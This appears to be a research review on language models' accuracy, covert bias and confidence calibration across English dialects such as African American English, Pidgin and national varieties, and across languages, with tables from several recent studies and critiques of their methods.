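Some researchers convert text into a dialect with a program that applies grammar rules, often from eWAVE, a database of 235 grammatical features across 77 varieties of English. The rules can destroy meaning, so a converted question may no longer have the same answer. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) shows how one such program turned advice to look for places with full parking lots into "Look places full parking lots". Another system illustrated a rule about past tenses with an example that dropped the word "yesterday", and the model applying the rule then dropped times altogether, turning "It rained on Monday" into "It has rained".

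A program that converts text by rule can also exaggerate a dialect. Each rule may describe something speakers do now and then, but applying many at once produces sentences hardly anyone would say. Oh and colleagues built a converter that uses fewer grammar rules and also changes spelling and vocabulary. Native speakers of six varieties preferred its output to that of an earlier eWAVE-based system in about 99% of comparisons.

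Translating with a model produces more fluent text, but the mix of dialect features may be wrong. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, had three models write tweets in AAE and compared them with real ones. Habitual "be" appeared 44 times per 10,000 sentences in the real tweets, 4 times in Llama 3 8B's and 88 times in GPT-4o-mini's. Llama also used "ain't" more than three times as often as people did. These models were writing new text, but their translations would probably have similar problems. An experiment will understate the effect of dialect if the translations contain too few of its features, and may measure how models respond to a caricature if they contain too many.

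Native speakers write the most natural versions, but they are slow and expensive, and they too can change the meaning. Researchers can also work in the other direction, starting from real AAE and writing the standard version. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) does this with 17,479 tweets. A model translated each one into Standard American English and then back into AAE. To separate the effect of dialect from translation errors, the study uses a measure called cDGI:

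cDGI = P(label for AAE = label for standard | label for AAE = label for back-translated AAE)

The label is the model's judgement of whether a tweet is positive, negative or neutral. The filtered comparison excludes tweets whose label changed after translation into standard English and back, because the translation may have altered them. It also uses only back-translations that AAE speakers found natural. For Gemma 3 27B, the labels for the AAE and standard English versions matched in 84.9% of all pairs and 86.6% of the filtered pairs, a difference within the margin of error. Translation errors therefore don't seem to explain much of that model's inconsistency.

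### Exam and logic questions in AAE

In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) had a model convert 2,850 questions from MMLU and 1,333 logic questions into AAE. Their instructions described eleven features of AAE and gave an example of each, such as leaving out "are" in "We better than before". AAE speakers rated a sample of the model's AAE sentences 7.97 out of 10 for realism. Seven models, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 3.2 3B, then answered both versions of each question.

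| Questions | GPT-4 Turbo, standard | GPT-4 Turbo, AAE | Average drop, seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | 82.1% | 74.5% | 7.3 points |
| Social science | 85.3% | 71.1% | 11.0 points |
| Humanities | 80.4% | 68.7% | 10.3 points |
| Logic | 63.8% | 62.0% | 3.8 points |

Every model did worse on AAE in every category. The smallest drop was 0.7 points, for Llama 3.2 on logic, and the largest was 15.3, for Gemma 2 on social science. The drop was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3.2 (p = 0.057). The test used only four category averages per model, so this result is not good evidence that Llama 3.2 was unaffected.

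To check whether converting the questions to AAE had changed their meaning, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo convert 100 of them back into Standard American English. Two people and GPT-4 Turbo compared the results with the originals and, on average, found no difference in meaning in 93.7% of them. One of the failures began as "Which of the following statements about a remote procedure call is true?" The AAE version was "Which one 'bout remote procedure call hold weight?", and the conversion back turned "hold weight" into "is significant". In one of the AAE answer options, "call" had become "holler at". "Call" is a technical term in programming, so the reader has to guess that "holler at" means the same. Neither "hold weight" nor "holler at" comes from the eleven features, so the converter was adding slang as well as changing the grammar.

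Damage of this kind could explain part of the gap. If 6.3% of the questions changed meaning and GPT-4 Turbo got all of them wrong, its accuracy on MMLU would fall by about 5.2 points (0.063 × 82.5). It actually fell by 10.7 points, from 82.5% to 71.8%. The true share of damaged questions could be higher than 6.3%, because a model that converts a garbled question back may guess the original meaning, which would hide the damage.

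However, another result suggests that most of the AAE questions were still answerable, and that GPT-4 Turbo could understand many of the ones it had been getting wrong. When the researchers used a longer prompt that included advice to expect different varieties of English, the model got 78.8% of the AAE questions right, 7 points more than before. Its score on the standard questions rose by only 1.1 points.

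Zhou and colleagues did not ask the models how confident they were or measure calibration, but two of their results bear on confidence. They asked a smaller set of questions ten times each and calculated the entropy of the answers:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers that chose option i. Entropy is 0 when all ten answers agree and rises as they spread out. It was higher on AAE for all seven models. For GPT-4 Turbo it rose from 0.54 to 0.90, while accuracy on these questions fell from 88% to 76%. To give a sense of scale, with base-2 logarithms nine answers against one have an entropy of 0.47, and seven against three have 0.88. If we treat agreement between repeated answers as confidence, the model was less confident on AAE, as it should have been.

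The researchers also counted words expressing tentativeness or certainty in the models' explanations. Explanations of AAE questions had more tentative words and fewer certain ones than explanations of standard English questions, which suggests that the models weren't equally sure in both dialects. But the counts don't show whether confidence fell far enough, or whether the tentative words came with wrong answers or right ones. The prompt also required the models to choose a letter, so they had no real opportunity to abstain.

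### Factual questions in AAE and West African Pidgin English

Coggins and colleagues worked with short factual questions from SQuAD, a widely used test set. An online tool converted them into AAE, a translation model converted them into Pidgin, and a speaker of the dialects reviewed the results. Three people then graded the answers to 100 questions in each variety from three models, 900 answers in all. They agreed closely on the answers that all three graded. The error rates were:

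| Model | Standard | AAE | Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45% | 48% | 53% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54% | 57% | 64% |
| Grok 2 | 56% | 55% | 69% |

The error rates are high even in Standard American English. The researchers left out the passages that go with the SQuAD questions, and some of the reference answers are outdated.

For Pidgin, the increase was statistically significant for GPT-4o-mini (p = 0.032) and Grok 2 (p = 0.007) but not for Gemini (p = 0.075). These p-values are rough because the tests ignored the pairing of the questions and treated the error rate for the standard dialect as exact, although it also came from just 100 questions.

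For AAE the difference was only 3 points, which seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' result. But with 100 questions per variety, the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points if we treat the two sets as independent samples, so the true gap could be 10 points. The two studies also used different AAE phrases. "What else pushin'" is much closer to standard English than "hold weight", so it may have been easier for the models to interpret.

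This study did not measure confidence either. The graders marked answers only as right or wrong, and the models had to reply in fewer than 20 words, which left little room for hedging. Coggins and colleagues report that models that answered wrongly rarely said they didn't understand the question. In a question about NASA, for example, a model confidently took the West African interjection "Chai" for the name of a scientist. The translation model may have added "Chai" itself, since factual questions rarely contain interjections. The researchers don't say how often such misreadings happened or whether wrong answers to the standard questions were any more hesitant.

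### Judgements about the writer

A model can treat dialect speakers worse without getting a fact wrong. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (*Nature*, 2024) by adapting the matched-guise technique, in which people hear recordings in different dialects or languages and rate the speakers. They gave models tweets in African American English (AAE) and Standard American English and measured the probability the models assigned to various adjectives as descriptions of the writer.

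*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) reports that most of the models associated AAE with adjectives more negative than any human stereotypes of African Americans recorded since the 1930s. The associations were more favourable when the prompt named the person's race. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that this contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. The training seems to have discouraged open prejudice without removing the reaction to dialect.

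Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked whether the bias gets worse when a model is given both versions together, as it might be when ranking job applicants. They used 2,019 AAE tweets with standard versions written by crowd workers. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a model the paper calls GPT-4.0-mini rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness and laziness. The models rated the tweets one at a time in one condition and in pairs in the other.

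The study measures the gap on each trait with Cohen's d:

d = mean difference between the paired ratings / standard deviation of those differences

When the models saw one tweet at a time, they rated the standard versions more favourably, mostly by small or moderate amounts (an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large). The gap was among the largest for how articulate the tweet was (0.59–0.69) and smallest for determination (below 0.2).

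Showing the tweets side by side widened most of the gaps. DeepSeek-V3's values of d rose by 52% on average. The model gave the standard tweets an average of 3.31 for being articulate and the AAE tweets 1.83. Across the three models and 12 traits, the standard tweets had the more favourable average in 35 of 36 comparisons. The exception was GPT-4.0-mini's rating for incoherence, which was worse for the standard tweets. The gaps may not widen in every model, because the effects were weaker in other versions of Llama.

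Telling the models which tweet was in which dialect widened the side-by-side gaps further for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini. The researchers present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues, who found more favourable associations when the prompt named the person's race. The findings could both be right, because this study named the dialect instead. A model might have learned to avoid negative statements about Black people without learning that AAE is a legitimate way to write.

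Some of the gap may come from spelling and punctuation rather than dialect. In one pair, the standard tweet begins "He is upstairs right now" and the AAE tweet "He up stairs right now". A model rated the standard version 2 for incoherence and the AAE version 5. Leaving out "is" is a feature of AAE, but the AAE tweet also runs its sentences together and has "its" for "it's" and "nite nite" for "night night". The crowd worker corrected all of this in the standard version. Many readers would find a message without full stops harder to follow in any dialect. A fairer test would include a standard tweet with the same spelling and punctuation as the AAE one.

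The researchers then tried to train the bias out of Llama 3.1 8B, but the training didn't reliably remove it, especially in side-by-side comparisons. They trained the model to give the AAE tweets the same scores it had given the standard versions. When it rated tweets one at a time, the gap shrank for some traits, including laziness and incoherence, but grew for others, including intelligence and aggression. When it compared tweets side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. These details are uncertain because the paper gives three different lists of the traits that improved, and no trait is on all three.

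### What confidence means when no rating is correct

These ratings have no correct answer to check confidence against, but Kondapally and colleagues did examine token probabilities, using a measure called Q. For each trait and each possible score, it is

Q = average of ln( P(score | AAE tweet) / P(score | standard tweet) )

If Q is positive, the model is more likely to give that score to AAE tweets. Llama 3.1 8B tended to have positive values for scores of 1 and 2 on favourable traits. Its Q for a politeness score of 2 was 0.62, so this low score was typically about 1.9 times as probable for the AAE tweet. Not every value fitted the stereotype; for example, a stupidity score of 3 was only about a third as probable for AAE tweets (Q = −1.10). For DeepSeek-V3, most values were close to zero.

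Kondapally and colleagues call this confidence. They warn that a model might rate two tweets as equally intelligent but be more confident in its rating of the standard one. This is a reasonable concern if an employer's software uses those probabilities to rank people. But confidence here can only mean how consistently the model would give the same number. A probability of 0.9 for a rating of 3 means that the model would nearly always answer 3, not that 3 has a 90% chance of being right.

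The models were also less consistent on AAE tweets when they rated the same tweet five times. DeepSeek-V3 repeated its rating for 53–71% of standard tweets, depending on the trait, but only 37–56% of AAE tweets. An employer who asked for only one rating would have no sign that another run might give a different one.

We could poll people to get a substitute for a correct answer. If 60% of raters gave a tweet a 3, a calibrated model would assign 3 a probability of 0.6. However, the raters might share the prejudice the study is meant to detect, so a model could be perfectly calibrated to their opinions and still be unfair. Comparing a model's ratings of the two versions of a tweet avoids this problem, but equal ratings aren't necessarily sensible, because one tweet is a poor basis for judging someone's intelligence in any dialect.

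Refusing may therefore be the best response. When given one tweet at a time, Llama 3.1 8B refused 42% of the AAE prompts and 39% of the standard ones, usually citing rules against profiling or judging people. When given two tweets side by side, it refused only 11%. The researchers excluded refusals from their analysis, so Llama's scores cover only the prompts it answered.

### Recognizing which English it is

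A model sometimes has to identify the variety of English to interpret a request correctly. For example, "red pants" means underwear to a British customer and trousers to an American. Oh and colleagues tested whether 17 models could identify nine national varieties of English from conversations that their converter had produced. The best models were right about 70% of the time. Accuracy was 69–72% (95% confidence interval) for Claude Opus 4.1, one of Anthropic's leading models in 2025, and 31–34% for the much smaller Qwen3 8B.

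When models misidentified a dialect, they tended to label Canadian and Philippine English as American, and Irish, Scottish and Indian English as British. Claude Opus 4.1 labelled Canadian English correctly 33% of the time and as American 31% of the time. For Qwen3 235B, the figures were 15% and 69%.

Part of this is reasonable, because a short message may contain nothing distinctive. The researchers therefore accepted more than one label when a conversation was valid in several varieties, so always answering "British" would have scored 37% on single-turn conversations. It would have scored only 26% on eight-turn conversations, which contain more clues. Small models also did worse on the longer conversations, which suggests that they were mostly guessing a common variety.

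Oh and colleagues did not measure confidence, and the models had to choose from a list. For a short message with no distinctive words, "I can't tell" would often be the best answer. A model that assumes such a message is American without saying so could give a confident wrong answer about the red pants. The study suggests that misidentification contributes to errors on other tasks, but Oh and colleagues didn't test whether the models answered questions worse when they got the variety wrong. Models may not always need to identify the variety, since a model can understand "what else pushin' the Amazon rainforest" without being able to name the dialect.

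The test also has limited relevance to AAE because the labels are countries, so a model that reads AAE and answers "American" would be correct. Some of the errors might reflect unnatural text, since the conversations were synthetic. But on real text from six of the varieties, Qwen3 8B still identified the country correctly only 38.9% of the time.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The two studies of accuracy used models released between 2023 and early 2025, which are well behind today's best. The gap between dialects did not close within that period. On MMLU, GPT-4 Turbo was more accurate than GPT-3.5 Turbo in both dialects, but switching to AAE raised its error rate by 10.7 points, from 17.5% to 28.2%. The older model's error rate rose by 6.8 points, from 33.8% to 40.6%. In relative terms, errors increased by about three-fifths for GPT-4 Turbo and a fifth for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

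Studies from 2026 still find biased associations in open-weight models. Abdullah and Orji tested ten such models on 260 sentences, each in four varieties. They measured how strongly the models associated each version with favourable or unfavourable adjectives for a tenant, a neighbour or a roommate. All ten associated AAE and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than Standard American English, and Nigerian Pidgin fared worst overall. Nigerian Standard English did better than the American standard for tenants but worse as the relationship became more personal. Since both Nigerian varieties imply the same nationality, the models seem to be responding partly to prestige. A model generated the Nigerian sentences, and two native speakers checked them. The study did not measure confidence in answers.

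*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested how six open-weight models would continue a text. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Across all the tweets tested, all six tended to prefer standard continuations even when the preceding text was in African American English. Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" triggered the strongest preference.

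This preference creates a problem for anyone who uses token probabilities as a confidence score. If a model assigns lower probability to AAE wording, a correct answer written in AAE may get a lower score than the same answer in Standard American English. The preference is not itself a factual error, and the study didn't test whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy.

None of these studies shows whether the leading models of late 2026 have closed the gap. Tests of covert bias usually rely on token probabilities, which closed models often don't provide. Accuracy is easier to test because it requires only a model's answers, so researchers could repeat Zhou and colleagues' experiment on any current chatbot. They could also measure confidence by asking the chatbot to give a percentage with each answer.

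## Confidence scores compared across dialects and languages

The most direct way to find out whether a model's confidence is less reliable in a dialect is to compute ECE and AUROC separately for the dialect and the standard variety. Few researchers have done this. There is much more data on languages, so claims about dialects are often inferred from results on languages, for example from Swahili to AAE. In one recent test on a dialect, the result was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

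### A dialect task with good calibration

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested a new type of system called a decision model. It takes a question and a fixed list of possible answers, and returns a choice, a probability for every answer and a confidence score, but it doesn't write text. TypeSafe released the first commercial decision model, Jev, in September 2026. TypeSafe says the training is aimed at calibrated decisions but has not published the method.

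The researchers ran Jev, 19 chat models and two very small open models on 18 labelling tasks from social science. In one task, the models had to label the dialect features in 266 examples of Indian English, choosing from 23 options, such as a missing article ("She is doctor"). This is closer to a linguistics exercise than to ordinary use, where someone who asks a question in Indian English wants an answer.

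Before running the study, Ibrahim and Zaki registered a prediction that Jev would be worse calibrated on this task than on its other tasks with short texts, since its training data probably contained little dialect. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was instead lower, at 0.063, compared with a median of 0.157 on the other seven tasks. The sample is small, but even the top of the 95% confidence interval (0.060–0.131) is below that median. Jev was also more accurate when its confidence was high. It labelled 92% of items correctly when its confidence was at least 0.9, compared with 71% of all items.

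Jev had the lowest ECE of the 22 models on this task. The next lowest, 0.181, was from one of the very small models, which got only 14% of the items right. Another small model, Verdict, which the researchers added later, had an ECE of 0.086 and an accuracy of 2%. A model that is nearly always wrong can have a low ECE if its confidence is also low. Jev's low ECE is more impressive because Jev was also accurate.

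The chat models did much worse, with ECEs from 0.265 to 0.712. All 19 had a higher ECE on the dialect task than their own median across tasks. Claude Opus 5, for example, had an ECE of 0.272 on the dialect task, against a median of 0.066. So the failure that Ibrahim and Zaki expected from Jev did appear in the kind of model that most people use. The comparison with Jev is not exact, because the chat models had to state their confidence as a number, while Jev's score is part of its normal output.

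However, the chat models' high ECEs may have little to do with dialect. Claude Opus 5 was badly calibrated on hard tasks generally, which is consistent with the hard-easy effect. It got 45% of the dialect items right. On a task about empathy in online peer support, it got 39% right and its ECE was 0.51. On a task about character types in fiction, it got 32% right and its ECE was 0.37.

The answer list may also have confused the chat models. One of the small models, which had no training for this kind of task, got 44% of the items right but had a macro-F1 of only 0.027. Macro-F1 averages the scores for each label, so rare labels count as much as common ones. If one label is correct for 44% of the items and a model always chooses it, that label scores 2 × 0.44 / 1.44 = 0.61 and the other 22 score 0. The average is 0.61 / 23 = 0.027, the same as the small model's score. So a single label evidently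 covers about 44% of the items, and most of the chat models would have been more accurate if they had always chosen it. Perhaps they understood the sentences but applied that label differently from the people who made the test.

Jev's good result on dialect doesn't extend to other material either. On the empathy task, its confidence was at least 0.9 on 78% of the items, but only 38% of those answers were right. Ibrahim and Zaki caution that one test on one dialect cannot certify that a model is fair.

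### Two ways for confidence to get worse

A rise in ECE and a fall in AUROC are different problems. Suppose a model gives half its answers a confidence of 0.90 and the other half 0.60, whatever dialect or language the question is in. The figures below are invented.

| | Standard variety | Dialect A | Dialect B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 0.90 confidence | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy at 0.60 confidence | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
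| Overall accuracy | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) are the same in the two dialects. In dialect A, the model is less accurate, but its confidence hasn't fallen to match. Subtracting 0.20 from every score would fix its calibration, and users can still put more trust in the more confident answers. In dialect B, the confidence scores no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

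Readers can't distinguish these two cases if a study reports only accuracy and ECE. Dialect B is worse for users because adjusting the scores can't restore the missing information.

### Accuracy, ECE and AUROC by language

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested eight open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on human-translated MMLU exam questions. They used 1,000 questions in each of 15 languages and measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option. For six of the models, they give averages for nine high-resource languages (those with a lot of text available for training), such as English, German and Korean, and six low-resource ones: Arabic, Bengali, Hindi, Indonesian, Swahili and Yoruba. Each cell gives the high-resource figure first.

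| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.6% / 36.3% | 0.217 / 0.230 | 0.674 / 0.611 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 51.7% / 38.0% | 0.243 / 0.296 | 0.709 / 0.652 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.1% / 14.6% | 0.301 / 0.388 | 0.656 / 0.625 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.9% / 35.1% | 0.167 / 0.271 | 0.776 / 0.604 |
| Phi-4 | 55.7% / 29.7% | 0.243 / 0.300 | 0.634 / 0.507 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 36.1% / 18.1% | 0.174 / 0.366 | 0.581 / 0.572 |

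Every model did worse on the low-resource languages by all three measures. Qwen2.5's AUROC fell by 0.17. DeepSeek's hardly fell, because its confidence was already poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, but its ECE doubled. Phi-4's AUROC in the low-resource languages was 0.507, barely better than chance.

Of the other two models, Qwen3 had an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.73 in the other languages, and Olmo 3 had 0.65 in English and 0.56 in the others. All eight models had a higher AUROC in English, by 0.06 to 0.16. Seven had a lower ECE in English, and Olmo 3 was poorly calibrated in every language.

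The high-resource averages include English, where Llama's ECE was 0.046. Without English, Llama's high-resource average rises from 0.217 to 0.238, slightly worse than its low-resource average. On this test, Llama's calibration gap was mainly between English and all other languages, including ones with plenty of text. Llama's AUROC results fit the resource explanation better. On Belebele, a reading test in 122 language varieties, its AUROC tended to be higher for languages with a larger share of web pages (rank correlation 0.66).

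Some of the accuracy figures are too low to reflect ignorance alone. The questions have four options, so guessing would get about 25% right, but Mistral got 0.1% right in Bengali, Qwen2.5 got 2% in Yoruba and DeepSeek got 1.1% in Korean. The models probably often failed to give an option letter in the expected form. Mistral's 0.1% is a single right answer, so its AUROC of 0.65 in Bengali shows only where that answer ranked by confidence. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues report that their main findings also hold under two other ways of scoring the answers, but these individual figures deserve little weight.

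The ECE figures have another problem, which shows up when we compare them with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If ECE weights each group of answers by its size, then

ECE ≤ average of |outcome − confidence| ≤ √(Brier score)

As usually calculated, ECE can't be larger than the square root of the Brier score, because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a group and an average is never larger than the root of the average square. Mistral's Brier score in Bengali was 0.117, so its ECE can't be more than 0.34, but the published value is 0.497. The study therefore seems to have used a different formula, at least for some results. A formula that gave every group equal weight could produce such numbers, but a handful of answers could then dominate the result. This problem doesn't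 affect the AUROCs, so they are better evidence than the ECEs that confidence scores work less well outside English.

### Overconfident in one model, underconfident in another

A model can have a high expected calibration error (ECE) because it is overconfident or because it is underconfident. Outside English, Llama had an average confidence of 34.5% and an accuracy of 41.2%, so it was underconfident by about 7 points. In Japanese it was underconfident by 19 points. Aya, which Cohere built for many languages, was overconfident by about 28 points outside English, with an average confidence of 76.9% and an accuracy of 48.8%. It was overconfident in English too. Yet the published ECEs outside English are similar, at 0.231 for Llama and 0.268 for Aya.

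Of the two models, only Aya fits the usual picture of a confidently wrong model, but Llama's confidence worsened more as a guide to which answers were right. In English, Llama was on average 23.8 points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, compared with 6.3 points in the other languages. Llama's AUROC dropped from 0.80 to 0.64, and Aya's from 0.75 to 0.68.

Aya's results in Korean are much like those for dialect A in the invented example. Its accuracy was 12 points lower than in English, but its AUROC was almost as high, at 0.72. In Swahili its AUROC was only 0.58, which is closer to dialect B. So the same model can have different problems in different languages.

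Zhou, Zhang and colleagues link the difference between the two models to their training, because in the later stages Llama's developers concentrated on English while Aya's developers focused on covering many languages. This explanation is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways.

The gap also depends on how researchers measure confidence. When Llama stated its confidence in open-ended answers to general questions, its ECE was 0.27 in English and 0.41 in the other languages. On maths problems, the true-or-false method gave ECEs of 0.11 in English and 0.13 in the other languages, while token probabilities gave 0.19 and 0.43.

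### Better signals in earlier layers

Llama's low AUROC outside English could mean that the model has no information about which of its answers are right, or that it has this information but its final probabilities don't reflect it.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, and normally converts only the last layer's output into token probabilities. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues applied the same conversion to every layer and recorded the probability each layer gave the model's final answer. In English, Llama's calibration improved all the way to the last layer. In many other languages, calibration was best in the late-middle layers, from about layer 24 in Llama and layer 26 in Aya, and then got worse.

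They then averaged the probabilities from all layers that were better calibrated than the last one. The answers stayed the same, so accuracy could not change.

| Model | ECE, last layer | ECE, averaged layers | AUROC, last layer | AUROC, averaged layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.224 | 0.118 | 0.641 | 0.739 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.244 | 0.131 | 0.683 | 0.686 |

Llama's earlier layers contained information about which answers were right, but the last layer obscured it. For Aya, averaging brought confidence closer to accuracy but didn't separate right answers from wrong ones any better. The researchers suggest that training mostly on English shapes the last layer to suit English, which makes confidence scores less reliable in other languages. The results are consistent with this but don't prove it, because the study didn't change how any model was trained.

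A much lower ECE at an earlier layer can also be misleading. On maths problems in Bengali, Llama got 18% right, and its ECE was 0.66 at the last layer but 0.016 at layer 23. A layer that gave every answer a confidence of about 0.18 would have an equally low ECE, even though its scores would not separate right answers from wrong ones.

### The languages of the question, the answer and the check

When a model grades its own answer, the question, the answer and the request to grade it can each be in a different language. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) varied all three separately in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*. They tested ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi.

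Each model answered 960 questions from each of three tests. The researchers asked every question in all six languages and, for each version, requested an answer in each of the six, which gave 36 answers per question. The model then graded each answer six times, with the grading instruction in a different language each time, and the researchers recorded the probability of "True". Because the answers stayed the same, the language of the grading instruction could change confidence but not accuracy.

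The language of the question had the largest effect on accuracy in MMLU. Models scored 19.8 points higher on the English versions than on the Hindi ones, while the requested answer language changed accuracy by at most 2.6 points. But some of the gap comes from bad translations. Reviewers found major defects in 2 of 24 English questions and in up to 10 of 24 in Hindi and Chinese, including fractions that had turned into dates. Converting questions into African American English can introduce errors too.

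The grading method could have hidden almost all of the gap between English and Hindi. Yeom and colleagues first had another model grade the answers, and by its grades the gap was only 3.8 points. People who checked a sample found that this model had accepted many wrong options, so the researchers scored these questions by matching the option letter instead.

Matching the language of the answer to that of the question or the grading instruction raised AUROC by about 0.02 to 0.03 on the other two tests, but it didn't reliably improve calibration. Changing only the language of the grading instruction moved average ECE by up to 0.04 and AUROC by up to 0.02. French instructions gave the lowest ECE on all three tests. These effects are small on average, but the confidence score for an individual answer could change completely. One correct answer in French got a confidence of 1.00 when the grading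 instruction was in English or French, and less than 0.001 when it was in Chinese or Hindi.

Confidence scores can separate right answers from wrong ones well even when accuracy is low. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, average accuracy was 31.6% and AUROC was 0.82. On the MMLU questions, accuracy was higher, at 52.3%, but AUROC was lower, at 0.69.

Another of the tests used questions about history, geography, culture and celebrities tied to each language. Models got 60.8% right when the question and the requested answer were both in the subject's language, and 48.5% when they were in two different languages, neither of them the subject's. AUROC (0.80 and 0.79) and ECE (0.26 and 0.27) barely differed. Asking about a Japanese subject in Japanese may therefore get a better answer without making the confidence score more reliable.

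These results concern one confidence signal in fairly small models. Yeom and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Krause and colleagues that looked at the wording users see. Models in that study did not hedge their answers to questions in Hindi and Amharic, even though their accuracy dropped.

A dialect study could vary the same three settings. Someone who writes in AAE will often get a reply in Standard American English, and a researcher may then ask for the confidence score in Standard American English too. If mixing varieties works like mixing languages, the scores could separate right answers from wrong ones slightly less well. The size of the effect is hard to guess because AAE and Standard American English are far closer than Hindi and English.

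### Do the findings on languages apply to dialects?

The main reason to expect similar results is that training text is scarce both for many languages and for dialects such as AAE. If scarcity lowers AUROC in Swahili, it could do the same in AAE. But languages that are rare on the web also tend to differ from English in other ways, so the correlation on Belebele doesn't show that scarcity is the cause.

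Script is one of those differences. Llama's AUROC averages 0.69 over the languages written in Latin letters and 0.59 over the rest. (The published averages are 0.71 and 0.59, apparently because they count Swahili and Yoruba, which use Latin letters, in the other group.) English dialects use the same letters as Standard English, so this part of the gap should not apply to them. Script can't be the whole explanation, though, because Llama's AUROC in Swahili was 0.61, about the same as in Arabic.

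Models also tend to split words from less common languages into more pieces, called tokens. Yeom and colleagues kept the English words "True" and "False" in every language partly for this reason. Each word is a single token in all ten of their models, but in French, Japanese, Korean and Hindi, at least one of the two translated words takes several tokens in most of the models. Dialect spellings such as "pushin'" can also split into unusual tokens, but most words in an AAE question have standard English spellings.

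The most important difference is probably how close a dialect is to its standard variety. A model can use facts it learned in standard English to answer a question in AAE, so its accuracy should fall less than it would in another language. In the experiment by Zhou, Wan and colleagues, accuracy fell by 7 to 11 points on exam questions in AAE. Llama's accuracy in *Beyond the Final Layer* was 20 points lower outside English. A smaller fall in accuracy limits how much overconfidence a dialect can add. If accuracy falls by 10 points and confidence doesn't change, average confidence minus accuracy rises by 10 points, and it can rise further only if the model becomes more confident in the dialect.

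A dialect's closeness to standard English may also make a model's confidence less likely to fall when it should. Llama's average confidence fell by 24 points outside English, more than its accuracy did. A question in Hindi looks very different from most of Llama's training text, but a question in AAE may look almost ordinary, especially if the only unfamiliar part is a common word with a local meaning. A model that is underconfident in Hindi could therefore be overconfident in AAE. The language studies give some reason to expect a lower AUROC in dialects, but they are a poor guide to whether a model will be overconfident or underconfident.

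Arabic would be a good place to test this, because its dialects differ more from Modern Standard Arabic than most English dialects differ from standard English, but they normally use the same script. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) contains about 3,000 multiple-choice questions that people translated and adapted into Syrian, Egyptian, Emirati, Saudi and Moroccan Arabic. Researchers could run an open-weight model on the same questions in each dialect and in Modern Standard Arabic, and compare accuracy, average confidence and AUROC. If AUROC fell in the dialects, a difference in script would not be the reason. If accuracy fell but average confidence and AUROC stayed the same, the model would be overconfident in the dialects, but its confidence would still help users decide which answers to check.

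## Tests on slang, idioms and invented expressions

Researchers test models on slang by giving them an expression, or a sentence with a gap where it belongs, and checking the answer. They can rarely ask the same question in two varieties of a language, because the slang expression is usually what the question is about. Most of these tests record only errors, so they show where models are likely to be wrong but not whether the wrong answers would sound confident.

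The tests also measure different abilities. One is knowing an expression, for example that "smoko" is Australian slang for a tea or cigarette break. Another is working out what an unfamiliar word means from a sentence such as "we'll knock off at 11 for smoko". A third is recognizing that an expression is made up. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. One that is good at working out meanings but bad at recognizing fakes will give a sensible explanation of a proverb that nobody has ever used. Treating an invented word, idiom or proverb as genuine is called false acceptance.

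A well-calibrated model would answer confidently about expressions it had learned, hedge when it had inferred a meaning from one sentence, and abstain when it had no evidence of the meaning.

### New Korean words, alone and in a sentence

Kim and colleagues tested recall and inference on the same new Korean words. One, *gapbunssa*, means a sudden awkward silence and combines one syllable from each of three words. The models defined each word first on its own and then with one example sentence. In another task, they chose from four options to fill a gap in a sentence. Each cell below gives the score for words older than the model's training cutoff, then the score for newer words.

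| Model | Word alone | With one sentence | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.9% / 0.1% | 6.7% / 5.3% | 71.1% / 63.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.9% / 25.8% | 71.9% / 51.8% | 98.3% / 94.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.8% / 11.2% | 62.2% / 41.8% | 92.8% / 86.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.5% / 19.5% | 70.0% / 41.5% | 97.8% / 100% |
| Average, 13 commercial models | 34.7% / 11.1% | 51.7% / 31.2% | 91.1% / 83.3% |
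| Average, 8 open-weight models | 11.1% / 1.1% | 31.4% / 15.3% | 76.5% / 59.8% |

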